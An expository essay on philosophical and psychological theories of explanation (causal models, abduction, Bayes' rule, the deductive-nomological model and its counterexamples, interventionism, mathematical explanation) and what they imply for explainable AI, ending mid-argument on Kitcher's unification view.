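# Explanation as causal reasoning and abduction: the evidence from psychology and philosophy, and what it means for explaining AI systems

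## The argument and the notions it uses

An explanation, in the everyday sense, answers a "why" question, such as why a barn burned down, why a friend cancelled dinner, or why a bank's software turned down a loan. Philosophers have long tried to work out what makes such an answer correct, mostly for explanations in science. Psychologists study how people come up with explanations and judge the ones they hear. Since about 2017, some computer scientists and psychologists have tried to apply findings from both fields to explainable AI (XAI), the field that works to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who have to rely on them.

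Two technical terms recur in all three fields. The *explanandum* is the fact or event to be explained, and the *explanans* is the statement or facts that explain it. If a lightning strike explains a forest fire, the fire is the explanandum and the strike is the explanans.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The case for building AI explanations on human ones goes roughly like this:

1. To explain an event is to give information about its causes.
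2. People cite only a few of an event's many causes. Contrast, normality and the listener's needs settle which ones.
3. People find causes by abduction, which means reasoning from an effect to a hypothesis that would account for it, and they accept the hypothesis that explains best.
4. Reasoning this way is a good enough guide to the truth.
5. Explanations meant for people should fit the way people explain.

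Conclusion: AI systems should give causal, contrastive and selected explanations of their outputs, and should help people weigh rival hypotheses. (A *contrastive* explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?"; the "that" is the *foil*.)

The premises come from different people, not all of whom accept every premise. In psychology the central figure is Tania Lombrozo. Her 2006 review, *The structure and function of explanations*, reported that explanations typically appeal to causes, and that knowledge of general patterns limits which causes people find probable or relevant. Her 2012 handbook chapter, *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, states premise 2 by distinguishing a complete explanation from a selected one. If Carl orders carrot cake rather than chocolate cake, the complete explanation could in principle go back to the origin of the universe, while the selected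 one is that carrot cake is his favourite. The chapter also supports premise 3 with experiments in which features that make an explanation seem better also make it seem more probable. But Lombrozo allows exceptions to premise 1, since mathematical explanations cite no causes, and treats premise 4 as an open question.

In AI, most people cite a long survey by the computer scientist Tim Miller, which first appeared as a preprint in 2017 and then in a journal in 2019. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The philosophical part opens with David Lewis's version of premise 1: "To explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." Miller's main findings are that explanations are contrastive, that people select them in a biased way, that citing causes works better than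 citing probabilities, and that explaining is a social act between an explainer and a listener. Miller uses these findings to argue for something close to premise 5. Researchers still start from this survey. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes its philosophical framework from it, and *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) applies the same view of explanation as contrastive, selective and social to models that process images together with text.

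A second group, around the psychologists Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein, has a different emphasis. Hoffman, Mueller and Klein (2017), in *Explaining explanation, part 2*, surveyed the variety of causal reasoning to broaden what designers of explaining systems consider. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, favoured tasks in which the user explores the system and the two adapt to each other. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, took abduction as the model: the user notices something surprising, generates candidate explanations, judges their plausibility, settles on one for now and keeps looking.

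The two halves of the conclusion have somewhat different origins. The half about causal, contrastive and selected explanations, which concerns what the system tells the user, is mostly Miller's. The half about weighing hypotheses, which concerns work the user does, owes more to Hoffman and Klein. The two lines meet in *Explaining Explanation, Part 4* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that users answer their own contrastive questions by probing a neural network with inputs designed to fool it. Still, a system could do well on one half and badly on the other, for instance by giving the user a neat contrastive sentence that discourages further thought.

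### Causes, models and counterfactuals

"Cause" is used in at least two kinds of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the examples "The drought caused the famine" and "Drowsy driving causes crashes". The first is about *single-event causation* (philosophers also call it token or actual causation), since it concerns a particular drought and a particular famine. The second is about *general causation*, and it can be true although many drowsy drivers get home safely. Premise 1 is about single events, and Miller likewise concentrates on why particular things happened, mostly leaving aside general scientific explanation. In AI, explaining why a model rejected a particular applicant is likewise different from explaining how it treats applicants in general.

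To make causal claims precise, much of this literature uses *structural causal models*. Such a model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each variable in terms of its direct causes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a fire that needs both a lit match and oxygen. Let M be 1 if someone lights the match and 0 if not, let O be 1 if oxygen is present and 0 if not, and let F be 1 if there is a fire and 0 if not. The only equation is

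F = M and O

or, as arithmetic, F = min(M, O), since the smaller of the two values is 1 only when both are 1. M and O are *exogenous*, meaning that their values come from outside the model, while F is *endogenous*, because the equation determines it. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The values of M and O fix the value of F, and nothing runs in the other direction.

That asymmetry matters when something interferes with the system. An *intervention* sets one variable from outside. It replaces the equation or given value for that variable and leaves the rest of the model alone, so only the variable's effects can change as a result. Suppose someone has lit a match in ordinary air, so that M = 1, O = 1 and F = 1. Dousing the fire with water sets F to 0, but M and O stay at 1 because neither is an effect of F. By contrast, someone who only *observes* that there is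 no fire, and knows that oxygen is present, can rightly conclude that nobody lit the match. In an everyday example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, seeing the lights on in a house is evidence that someone is home, but switching them on yourself is no evidence that anyone else is there.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, for example that there would have been no fire if nobody had lit the match. One can use a causal model to calculate whether such a claim is true.

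1. Start from what actually happened: M = 1, O = 1, F = 1.
2. Intervene on the match: replace M = 1 with M = 0, and keep O = 1 and the equation for F.
3. Solve again: F = min(0, 1) = 0.

So there would have been no fire without the match. Setting O = 0 instead gives the same result for oxygen. On the simplest counterfactual account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, so the match and the oxygen are equally causes of the fire.

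The simplest account, that an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it, gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose either lightning (L) or a match (M) is enough to start a fire (F), so that F = max(L, M), and both occur. The fire would still burn if either one were removed, so the account implies that neither was a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), forty years of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this type. The structural models remain usable because they encode what would happen under each possible intervention without settling how to define "cause".

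The simple test does give a sensible answer for the fire with one match and plenty of air, but it doesn't explain why people mention the match and leave out the oxygen. Nothing in F = min(M, O) accounts for this, since the two variables enter the equation in the same way. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the difference by adding a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. Oxygen is normally there and lit matches are not, so the match stands out. In a chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen counts as a cause as well. On their view, the equations describe objective dependence, which one could in principle test by intervening, while the ranking reflects habits, rules and context. Two people can therefore agree on every equation and still disagree about what "the" cause was. This also shows that premises 1 and 2 are separate claims, since premise 1 needs only the equations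 and premise 2 needs something like the ranking.

The equations also don't settle which variables to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a model of a gas grill with variables for the gas knob, the igniter, the flame and the meat, but none for oxygen, on the assumption that there is enough. Nobody could use that model to explain a failed barbecue by a lack of oxygen. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once someone has chosen suitable variables, there is a fact of the matter about which equations are correct. Even so, the choice of variables limits what a person or a program that generates explanations can cite as a cause.

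### Deduction, induction, abduction and Bayes' rule

Premise 3 is about how people get to a cause when all they have is the effect. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of inference, and the examples below for induction and abduction are those of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011):

- Deduction: all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal.
- Induction: 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both.
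- Abduction: Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and now someone has seen them jogging together, so they have made up.

In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In the other two inferences, the conclusion may be false even if the premises are true. Louise may belong to the remaining 4 per cent, and Tim and Harry may be former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. An induction rests on frequencies alone, while an abduction appeals to how well the conclusion would explain the evidence. An abduction can still use statistical evidence, as when someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others concludes that all elephants are grey on the ground that this would best explain the sightings.

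"Abduction" has two meanings. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the term, used it for coming up with hypotheses. Most philosophers now use it for accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A person can be good at one of these and poor at the other, so it helps to reserve "abduction" for producing candidates and to call the acceptance step *inference to the best explanation*, or IBE. Premises 3 and 4 each include both steps. The distinction matters especially for premise 4, because choosing well among the candidates is of little use if they don't include the true hypothesis.

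The standard yardstick for the acceptance step is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where the bar means "given". P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. In words: start from how probable the hypothesis was, and raise that figure if the hypothesis made the evidence more probable than it was overall, or lower it if less.

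An example with invented figures illustrates the rule. Suppose a match starts one forest fire in ten and lightning starts the other nine. Investigators find a spent match at 60 per cent of the match fires and, because walkers litter, at 2 per cent of the lightning fires. If they find one at a particular fire, the probability that a match started it is (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9), which is 0.06 / 0.078, or about 77 per cent. The find raises that probability from 10 per cent and makes a match a more likely cause than lightning.

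The rule contains no term for explanation. Being elegant, or accounting for many things at once, makes a hypothesis more probable only if it raises the hypothesis's prior or likelihood. Premise 4 is well supported if the best explanation is usually also the most probable hypothesis, but if the two often differ, people who follow premise 3 will often believe something false.

### How people explain and how they should

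Premises 2 and 3 describe what people do, premise 4 is about whether doing it leads to true beliefs, and premise 5 is a recommendation. So an experiment that finds people favouring simple explanations is evidence for premise 3, but by itself it isn't evidence for or against premise 4. Premise 1 is harder to classify, because philosophers have mostly offered their theories as standards for good scientific explanation, as Lombrozo points out, and psychologists then borrowed them as hypotheses about ordinary thinking.

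In some cases, people's reasoning meets the standard. Suppose sprinklers put out a small fire in a barn, and someone asks whether the barn would have burned down if the sprinklers had failed. Under the rules for interventions, the reasoner should imagine the sprinklers off and the fire still there, and should not infer from the sprinklers being off that there was no fire. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people follow the correct pattern.

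According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on abduction, most philosophers agree that people use inference to the best explanation (IBE) all the time, in daily life and in science, but whether they are justified in doing so is still disputed. In her 2012 chapter, Lombrozo argues that psychologists can't assess how well people make explanatory inferences without a worked-out theory of what those inferences are supposed to compute. She also allows that people might prefer simple explanations because their working memory is limited, in which case the preference need not favor true explanations. The 2006 review warned that explanations draw on what a person already believes, so false beliefs produce explanations that help sustain those beliefs.

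This makes premise 5 riskier than it looks. If premise 4 fails in some area, a machine that explains as people do will be convincing there for the wrong reasons. Miller recognizes this possibility but is not very concerned about it. He suggests that when the aim is to win a user's trust, persuading the user that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better. Such an explanation might satisfy premise 5, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 1, because a cause that did not operate is not part of the event's causal history.

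## What makes an explanation causal

Premise 1 is that explaining an event means giving information about its causes. In the decades after 1948, the leading theory of scientific explanation was instead that explaining an event means deriving it from laws of nature. Philosophers came to give causes the larger role mainly because of a few simple cases in which an event can be derived from laws without being explained.

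### Explanation as derivation from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out what philosophers now call the *deductive-nomological model* ("nomological" means roughly "having to do with laws"). On this model an explanation is an argument of the following form:

- C1, C2, …, Ck (statements of particular conditions)
- L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)
- Therefore, E (a description of the explanandum)

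Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and is in hot water. The laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room, so the column drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises.

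Hempel and Oppenheim required four things of a sound explanation:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The explanans is true.

An explanation then has the same form as a prediction, and differs only in that the event has already happened. Hempel and Oppenheim were also willing to call this kind of explanation causal. They wrote that the conditions jointly "cause" the event in the sense that events of that kind always follow conditions of that kind. So they did not object to premise 1 itself, but they understood causes as nothing more than regularities, and the counterexamples apply directly to that view.

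### Three derivations that explain nothing

The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of a history of the subject, collects the standard counterexamples. One of them, due to Sylvain Bromberger, is about a vertical flagpole on level ground in bright sunshine. Because light travels in straight lines, the height of the pole (H), the length of its shadow (S) and the angle of the sun above the horizon (A) are related by

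S = H / tan A

When the sun is at 45 degrees, tan A is 1, so a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. That derivation seems to explain the length of the shadow. But the equation can be rearranged as H = S × tan A, which gives the height of the pole from the shadow and the angle. This second derivation meets all four conditions: the height follows logically, the derivation needs the law about light, anyone with a tape measure can test it, and every statement in it is true. But few people would accept that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 10 metres long. Salmon's reason is that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

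The second case is a forecast:

- The reading on this barometer has just dropped sharply.
- Whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply, a storm follows.
- Therefore, a storm is coming.

Salmon assumes for the sake of argument that the generalization is a true law. The derivation then again meets all four conditions and is a good prediction, but it doesn't explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both the storm and the drop in the reading. A defender of the model could reply that the generalization isn't a law, since a pump can lower the reading on a fine day. That makes the barometer a weaker counterexample than the flagpole, where the law is not in dispute. But if the generalization is a law, the regularity view of causes wrongly counts the falling reading as a cause of the storm.

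Salmon devised the third case himself:

- John Jones is a man who regularly takes birth control pills.
- No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant.
- Therefore, John Jones does not become pregnant.

The argument also meets all four conditions, because it is valid, its premises are true and testable, and its conclusion doesn't follow without the generalization. But it fails to explain the outcome, because Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Hempel and Oppenheim's second condition ensures that the derivation needs the law, but not that everything the law mentions matters to the outcome. An irrelevant detail that would be harmless in an argument makes an explanation misleading about what the outcome depended on.

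Some explanations would also have made poor predictions. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, and untreated syphilis explains why a patient has it. Yet only about 25 per cent of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the right prediction for any one of them is that they won't. This case counts against Hempel's later extension of the 1948 model to statistical laws, which required an explanation to make what it explains highly probable. It doesn't count against the 1948 model itself, which Hempel and Oppenheim restricted to laws without exceptions.

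Hempel replied that the flagpole and the pills raise only "pragmatic" issues, about what people find useful or illuminating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* calls this reply cogent but notes that nearly everyone who has tried to improve on the model since has accepted the criticisms. Bas van Fraassen supported the pragmatic view with a story about a tower whose owner chose its height so that its shadow would reach a certain length. In that setting, the shadow seems to explain the height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports several critics' answer that the owner's *desire* for such a shadow explains the height. The desire existed before the tower did, so the story gives no reason to think that the direction of causal explanation depends on the listener's interests.

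### Causal processes and causal histories

If the missing ingredient is causation, a theory of explanation needs an account of causation. Salmon (1984) gave one in terms of physical processes and interactions. A *causal process* is one that can carry a mark, as a baseball in flight carries a scuff. A moving shadow is only a pseudo-process, because a distortion made at one point disappears unless someone keeps renewing it. A *causal interaction* occurs when two processes meet and both come away changed, as when two cars collide and dent each other. On this account, explaining an event means tracing at least some of the processes and interactions that led up to it, along with those that make up the event itself.

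This gives the right result for the flagpole, because light travels past the pole to the ground and nothing travels from the shadow to set the pole's height. It does less well with Jones. When he swallows a pill, it dissolves, parts of it enter his bloodstream and his body breaks them down, all through continuous physical processes. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that tracing these processes does not reveal that the pills are irrelevant. He made the same point about billiards. A cue gives the ball momentum and leaves chalk on it, and the ball carries both across the table, but only the momentum helps to explain where the next ball goes.

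Salmon conceded the point in 1997. He proposed that an explanation needs both connecting processes and statistical relevance, meaning that the factor it cites changes the probability of the outcome. Under this proposal, the pills don't explain why Jones didn't get pregnant, because the probability of pregnancy among men is zero with or without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that the combination works in general. The same correlations among A, B and C can arise if B causes both A and C, or if A causes B and B causes C, and facts about physical processes may not show which is true.

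Omissions are also a problem for Salmon's account. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a patient dies because a doctor failed to help. No energy or momentum passes from the failure to the death, so there is no causal process to trace. Some philosophers conclude that omissions are not literally causes. That conclusion is hard to accept, because many everyday explanations cite something that nobody did.

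David Lewis's view accounts for this case better. He held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which consists of its causes, their causes and so on back. Lewis understood causation through counterfactuals, so he didn't need a physical link. The doctor's failure to help explains the patient's death because the patient would have lived if the doctor had helped. The information can also be quite limited. "Something in the engine overheated" explains a breakdown to some extent, though it doesn't identify which part overheated or when.

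Lewis's view may let too many causes into an explanation. Exactly how a window shatters when a rock hits it depends slightly on many things, including the gravity of distant bodies, and it would be odd to include them all in an explanation of why it shattered. Michael Strevens therefore proposed a "two-factor" account in his 2008 book *Depth*. On this account, according to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a causal influence on an event belongs in the explanation only if it also passes a test of relevance. The test starts with causal facts that together guarantee the event, then removes or weakens whatever isn't needed to guarantee it. In the window example, this replaces the rock's exact weight with "heavy enough" and removes the distant bodies.

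A follower of Lewis can answer part of this without a second test. The window would have shattered even without the pull of a distant planet, so on a counterfactual account that pull didn't cause the shattering, though it may have affected exactly where the cracks ran. But the shattering did depend on many other remote causes, such as the building of the house. Lewis could accept that mentioning them gives some explanation, and say it is a poor one because the listener wanted something else. This is also compatible with premise 1, since premise 2 covers the choice among causes.

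### Parts, activities and organisation

Many philosophers of biology hold that explaining something requires describing the *mechanism* that produces it, not just listing its causes. The description covers the mechanism's parts, what they do, and how they are organised in space and time. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave an influential version of this view in 2000, in which mechanisms consist of entities that engage in activities such as pushing or attracting. The approach suits the life sciences, where strict laws are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with the action potential, the electrical signal of a nerve cell. A mechanistic explanation describes the cell's membrane, its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close.

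On this view, a true causal statement can fall short of a full explanation. For example, a randomized trial may show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. The mechanists also use a non-causal relation, the one between parts and the whole they make up. Pistons and cylinders are parts of an engine rather than causes of it, and the mechanists explain the engine's behaviour by describing the causal relations among those parts.

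Anyone giving a causal explanation must decide how much lower-level detail to include. Craver argued that the original Hodgkin-Huxley model of the action potential was only a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to the opening and closing of channels without specifying the molecular machinery behind it. Elliott Sober argued more generally in 1999 that adding lower-level facts never spoils an explanation, and at worst makes it explain too much.

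There are good reasons to reject Sober's claim. Smoking makes a difference to most or all cases of lung cancer, while any single carcinogen in the smoke makes a difference to only some of them. Smoking therefore explains why the disease is so common better than even a detailed account of one carcinogen would. Similarly, when a gas expands to twice its volume at constant temperature, its pressure falls by half. Even if someone could trace the path of every molecule, of which there are about 6 × 10²³ in a mole, the result would leave out an important fact: an enormous number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. An explanation in terms of volume and temperature makes this clear.

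Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that mechanists ask for *relevant* detail, and tried to say when an explanation has enough of it. That is the right kind of reply, but "relevant" is hard to define. It can't include every factor that makes some difference to the phenomenon, because quantum-level variations often affect what molecules do, and mechanists normally stop at molecules. Which details are relevant probably depends on what is being explained. The molecular structure of the channels matters a great deal for explaining why they open, but much less for explaining how the signal arises once they do. More mechanistic detail therefore doesn't always make an explanation better.

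### What would change under an intervention

James Woodward's theory, *interventionism*, starts from what people can do with causal knowledge. In the simple version given in *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward, 2022), X causes Y if and only if it is possible to intervene to change X, and Y would change under some such intervention. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, but it must be one that would change Y, if at all, only through X. If the patients who receive a drug also receive more nursing, giving them the drug isn't an intervention in this sense, because the nursing may be what helps them.

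The simple version needs an addition for causes that work along two routes. Birth control pills can raise the risk of blood clots directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which brings its own risk of clots. If the two effects cancelled out, giving women the pill would not change the overall rate of clots, and the pill would wrongly seem unrelated to them. Experimenters could detect the direct effect by keeping pregnancy constant, for instance by studying only women who could not become pregnant. More carefully, then, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while variables on other routes from X to Y are held fixed. Variables on the route being tested should be left free to change, since fixing them would hide the effect.

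Woodward applies the condition to the flagpole. With the sun at 45 degrees, cutting the pole from 10 metres to 6 shortens the shadow from 10 metres to 6. Replacing the sun with a lamp at a different angle also changes the shadow, so the pole's height and the light's angle are both causes of the shadow's length. If someone instead shines a lamp on the far half of the original shadow, only 5 metres remain dark, but the pole is still 10 metres high and the sun hasn't moved. The shadow's length is therefore not a cause of the pole's height or the sun's angle.

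For an undisturbed pole, S = H / tan A and H = S × tan A are equally accurate. After the second lamp goes on, H = S × tan A gives a height of 5 metres, which is wrong. S = H / tan A still gives the right answer when someone changes the height or the angle. The condition also rules out the explanations in the other two cases, because pumping air out of the barometer's case lowers the reading but brings no storm, and taking away Jones's pills doesn't make him pregnant.

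For Woodward, a causal explanation includes a generalization that holds under at least some interventions and the actual values of the causes, and from these we can work out what would have happened if things had been different. For example, physicists can explain the strength of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire with Coulomb's law and facts about the wire. They can use the same law to calculate the field if the wire were bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

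Woodward's interventionist theory doesn't require strict laws or physical contact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computational explanation of how a system turns inputs into outputs counts as causal on this theory if it correctly describes how the outputs would vary under interventions on the inputs. Many mechanists would call the same explanation a sketch at best, since it includes little detail about the underlying hardware or tissue. Interventionism is therefore the more convenient version of premise 1 for anyone who wants causal explanations of software, and researchers already use interventions to study neural networks.

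Critics of the interventionist theory complain that it is circular, because to intervene on X is to *cause* a change in X, so the theory uses causation to define causation. Woodward accepts that the theory doesn't reduce causation to anything else, but argues that one can still connect causal direction to ordinary features of the world. For example, over a day the sun's angle changes while a pole's height stays the same, so the two vary independently, but the length of the pole's shadow varies with the angle. One can observe this pattern without touching the pole, and if there are no hidden common causes, it suggests that the height and the angle are causes and the shadow's length is their effect.

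Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, object that any such connection between statistics and causal direction is contingent at best, and they doubt that statistical patterns give causation its direction. Woodward agrees that the connection is contingent, so the patterns are best seen as evidence of direction. This dispute need not be settled for Premise 1 to hold, since explanations can cite causes even if nobody can define "cause" in other terms.

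### Depth and invariance

Causal explanations can be correct and still differ greatly in quality. Hitchcock and Woodward, in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, contrast Newton's explanation of the tides with the explanation that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal. They base their measure of the difference on *invariance*, the range of changes over which a relationship holds. Hooke's law, F = −kX, relates how hard a spring pulls back to how far it is stretched. It holds for moderate stretches and fails when the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², holds over a far wider range of masses and distances, though it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

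A relationship that holds over a wider range of conditions can usually be used to answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise. Ignoring air resistance, Galileo's law, v = gt, gives the speed of a stone t seconds after someone drops it near the ground, with g fixed at about 9.8 metres per second squared. After two seconds, the speed is about 19.6 metres per second. Newton's theory adds that g = GM/r², where M is the mass of the Earth and r is the distance from its centre. If the Earth had twice the mass at the same size, the speed would double. If someone dropped the stone from a height of one Earth radius, r would double, g would fall to a quarter, and the speed after two seconds would be only about 4.9 metres per second. Galileo's law would still give 19.6 in both cases. Newton's explanation is deeper because it includes more of what the speed depends on.

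An explanation can apply to more things without being deeper in this sense. A statement that combined Galileo's law with Boyle's law about the pressure of gases would cover more systems than either law alone, but it would explain the pressure of a particular gas no better than Boyle's law does. Hitchcock and Woodward would also deny that an explanation of how a neural circuit works in one species becomes deeper when biologists find the same circuit in others. Philosophers who tie explanation to unification tend to value breadth more.

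Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have raised a problem with measuring depth this way. An explanation in terms of molecules can seemingly always answer more what-if questions than one in terms of pressure and temperature, so it should always be deeper, and the case against endless detail would fail. Woodward's later work suggests an answer. Once the values of the coarse variables are fixed, the finer ones may make almost no further difference to what is being explained. For example, if a gas's volume and temperature are fixed, moving one molecule to the other side of the container leaves the pressure practically unchanged. The molecular explanation covers the effect of that move, but this adds almost nothing to our understanding of why the pressure is what it is.

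## Explanations by purpose, reason, kind and mathematics

Many good answers to "why" questions don't seem to mention a cause. People have hearts to pump blood, an animal has stripes because it is a tiger, and a man phones his mother because he wants to cheer her up. Other answers cite only a fact of arithmetic. Each is a possible counterexample to premise 1, that explaining an event means giving information about its causes, and the mathematical cases are the hardest for a causal theory.

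### Strawberries and bridges

A mother tries and fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. According to Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, the explanation is that 23 is not divisible by three.

Lange's second example is a walk through eighteenth-century Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four landmasses. Nobody managed to cross every bridge exactly once, and Leonhard Euler showed why. Each time a walker passes through a landmass, they use two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. If the walk crosses every bridge exactly once, only the landmasses where it starts and ends can therefore have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, one landmass had five bridges and the other three had three each, so all four had an odd number and the walk was impossible.

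Lange grants that the number of strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure. She would have succeeded with 24, which is enough to make the number a cause on most theories of causation, including Woodward's. But he argues that the explanation works by showing that the failure was inevitable, more strictly so than any causal law could make it, and not by describing causes. If gravity had followed a different law, many things would have happened differently, but 23 strawberries would still not have divided into three equal shares.

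These mathematical explanations seem to rely on some causal facts, for instance that strawberries don't multiply when someone hands them out and that walking over one bridge doesn't destroy another. Lange replies that the question already takes these facts for granted. If a bridge collapsed halfway through a walk, the walk would no longer count as an attempt to cross that arrangement of bridges.

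His best case is probably the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the weight of another. It has at least four equilibrium positions, meaning positions in which both weights stay put if placed there at rest. In the simplest version there are exactly four, because each arm can point straight up or straight down. A physicist can find them by calculating the forces, which gives a causal explanation. The other explanation needs only the fact that two angles fix the position of the whole system:

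1. Each angle comes back to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions form the surface of a torus, which is the shape of a ring doughnut.
2. The potential energy gives every point on this surface a "height". The equilibria are the low points, the peaks and the saddle points.
3. On a torus, leaving aside degenerate cases, the number of low points minus the number of saddles plus the number of peaks is zero.
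4. There is at least one low point and at least one peak, so there are at least two saddles, which makes four equilibria or more.

The same argument covers double pendulums with springs or unevenly distributed weight, though the forces in them are quite different. Lange points out that separate force calculations for two such pendulums would make it look like a coincidence that both have at least four equilibria. The argument uses Newton's second law, but Lange counts that as part of the framework within which any force would have to act.

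Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, object that Lange gets his results by moving causal facts from the answer into the question. Lange says that "why do bees build hexagonal cells?" has a causal answer, because natural selection favoured bees that saved wax. But if someone asks why bees that divide a comb into equal areas use at least as much wax as hexagons would need, the only answer left is geometrical. If that is enough to make an explanation mathematical, Jha and colleagues argue, one could turn any application of mathematics into a mathematical explanation by rewording the question. The objection is fair, because Lange relies on context to settle what the question takes for granted and admits that the context can be ambiguous.

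### What the outcome depends on

Another response is that these explanations may not be causal, but necessity doesn't make them explanatory. Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, imagine someone who knows that dividing 23 strawberries evenly was mathematically bound to fail, but has no idea what number would have worked. It isn't clear that this person has an explanation. If she learns that 24 would have worked, she has a thin one, and if she learns the general rule, she has a good one. The failure is equally necessary at every stage, so her explanation must improve because she learns how the outcome depends on the number of strawberries.

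They make a similar point about Königsberg, using a round trip, which requires every landmass to have an even number of bridges. Suppose someone checked by trial and error all the connected networks of four landmasses with at most two bridges between any pair, and found that a round trip was possible in exactly those where every landmass had an even number. That finding would explain a little, and like Euler's theorem it wouldn't depend on building materials or physical laws. But it would be a shallower explanation than the theorem, because it wouldn't apply to larger networks. So depth seems to increase with the range of changes an explanation covers, as Hitchcock and Woodward hold for causal explanations.

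Alexander Reutlinger has developed this idea into a *counterfactual theory of explanation*. Reutlinger and Saatsi (2017) summarise it in *Scientific Explanation Beyond Causation* as the view that causal and non-causal explanations both explain by revealing how the explanandum depends counterfactually on the explanans. The theory fits Königsberg well, because if any one of the seven bridges had been missing, only two landmasses would have had an odd number of bridges, and a walk crossing each of the remaining six exactly once would have been possible.

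Counterfactuals can run in both directions, which is the flagpole problem again. If the mother had managed to share her strawberries equally, she would not have had 23 of them, but her success would not explain how many she had. Woodward solves this problem with interventions, but a theory that also covers cases where nobody could intervene needs another source of direction. Jansson and Saatsi suggest looking at which fact settles the other: having 23 strawberries settles that they can't be shared equally among three, but the fact that they can't be shared equally doesn't settle how many there are.

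That test works for the strawberries, but it can't be a complete answer. The side and area of a square each determine the other, so the test can't show which explains which.

Lange's own account has the same problem. *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* (Craver and Povich, 2017) reverses each of his examples. In one, the reversed explanation of why Mary doesn't have 23 strawberries is that she shared them equally among her three children, and 23 is not divisible by three. This argument is as valid as the original and uses the same mathematical fact, but it doesn't explain the size of the pile. According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Lange replies that his account already excludes the reversals because of the role the empirical fact plays in a legitimate explanation. Craver and Povich think the direction comes from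 facts about the world, such as that the pile is the source of the portions. That seems right, and it means that even the most mathematical of these explanations need something besides mathematics.

### Explanation as unification

Philip Kitcher proposed in papers from 1981 and 1989 that explanation is fundamentally about economy rather than causes or necessity. On his view, science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many phenomena. A derivation explains only if its pattern belongs to the set that covers the most phenomena with the fewest patterns. Newton's theory explains so much because one pattern, with different forces and masses filled in, covers planets, tides and falling stones.

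This view can accommodate mathematical explanations, since a derivation that uses arithmetic can unify as well as any other. Kitcher also argued against simply listing causes. Lange recounts that more boys than girls were born in London in each of 82 successive years in the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. A complete causal history of every birth would still make this look like a huge coincidence, but R. A. Fisher's evolutionary explanation of the sex ratio shows that it wasn't.

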